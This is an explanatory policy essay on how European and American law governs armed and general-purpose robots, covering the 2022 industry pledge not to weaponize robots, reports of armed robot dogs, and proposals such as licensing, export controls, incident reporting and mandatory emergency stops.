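Police and border forces operate among civilians, yet the Machinery Regulation exempts machines built for police purposes. The AI Act's list of high-risk police uses covers activities such as assessing evidence and predicting offences, not physical force. An armed patrol robot could therefore face fewer product rules than a warehouse robot, although general law on police use of force would still bind the officers in charge.

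The law works better when military technology moves to civilian use than when the reverse happens. AI built for an army comes under the AI Act if someone later puts it to civilian use, and a company that sold former military humanoids to European factories would have to make sure they complied with the Machinery Regulation.

### The promise not to arm robots

Six robotics companies tried to set a limit themselves in an open letter in October 2022 (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree). They promised not to weaponize their mobile general-purpose robots or the software that enables them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that would make the robots harder to arm.

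The letter binds only its signatories and provides for no inspections or penalties. They added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The signatories can also sell unarmed robots to armies without breaking their pledge.

No signatory is confirmed to have mounted a weapon on its own robot, so the promise seems to have held in the narrowest sense. But it has done much less to stop others from arming robots. An American company, Throwflame, sells a flamethrower-equipped robot dog that appears to use a Unitree body. If NTN24 correctly identified the robots in Haiti, soldiers there bolted rifles to another Unitree model. Neither case shows that Unitree helped, but a company can hardly check what everyone who buys a $1,600 robot from a shop intends to do with it.

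Open Robotics has even less control, because anyone can download its widely used Robot Operating System for free. The letter also lacks the companies most enthusiastic about armed robots, since Ghost Robotics didn't sign and Foundation didn't exist yet.

### Proposals to close the gap

In 2018, Congress barred people from flying armed drones without federal permission, with fines of up to $25,000, but no matching federal ban covers walking robots. Massachusetts legislators have considered a bill, backed by Boston Dynamics, that would ban the sale and use of armed robots, with exceptions for the military. Such bans would be fairly easy to enforce against companies that advertise armed robots. They would do little to stop armies, which have the most reason to arm robots, or individuals who attach guns to robots at home.

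A broader scheme would require a licence for every strong general-purpose robot before it went on sale. Regulators could then test the model's decisions as well as the stop button. The cost would fall heavily on small firms, and about 98% of companies in Europe's machinery sector are small or medium-sized. The next software update could also make a licence out of date. Regulators could limit both problems by licensing only robots above a certain strength and requiring new tests when an update adds a dangerous task, such as cooking.

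**Export controls.** Since September 2024 China has prohibited exports of civilian drones for military use, even if the drones aren't on its list of controlled goods. It could extend this rule to robot dogs and humanoids. Western controls would have less effect, because Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. Any country would find it hard to control cheap robots that pass through several resellers, and strict controls would also delay deliveries to hospitals and universities. Export controls are better suited to large orders than to the handful of robots seen in Haiti.

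By August 2028, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or sooner if someone dies. American regulators have required reports of crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021 but have no similar system designed for home robots.

Companies may object that reports invite lawsuits and that raw accident counts mislead, since a popular robot will have more accidents than one that sells poorly. Regulators could fix the counts by also collecting hours of use. The lawsuit objection is more serious for near misses, which companies can easily keep quiet about. The AI Act's reporting duty generally covers only actual harm, so a robot arm that narrowly missed an employee's head wouldn't count. The Commission must consider serious "close calls" when it decides which machines need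 stricter assessment, but it depends on member states for the data. Confidential reports of near misses, which aviation has used for decades, would give it more data.

**Required stop functions.** The United States could copy the European rule that an emergency stop must be available at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. The rule exempts machines that a stop button wouldn't make safer, so it needn't apply to a humanoid that could fall on someone when stopped. Makers could exploit this exception if they decided for themselves when it applied, so an independent assessment would be worth its cost in those cases.

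Armies have a stronger objection to a stop function, because an enemy could use it too. The White House's June memorandum also opposes letting a company disable AI that American forces depend on. That is a good reason to keep a manufacturer's remote off switch out of a military robot, but it doesn't apply to a switch under the army's own control. If an army removed the civilian stop button from a humanoid, a factory that later bought the robot would need proof that someone had put the button back and tested it.
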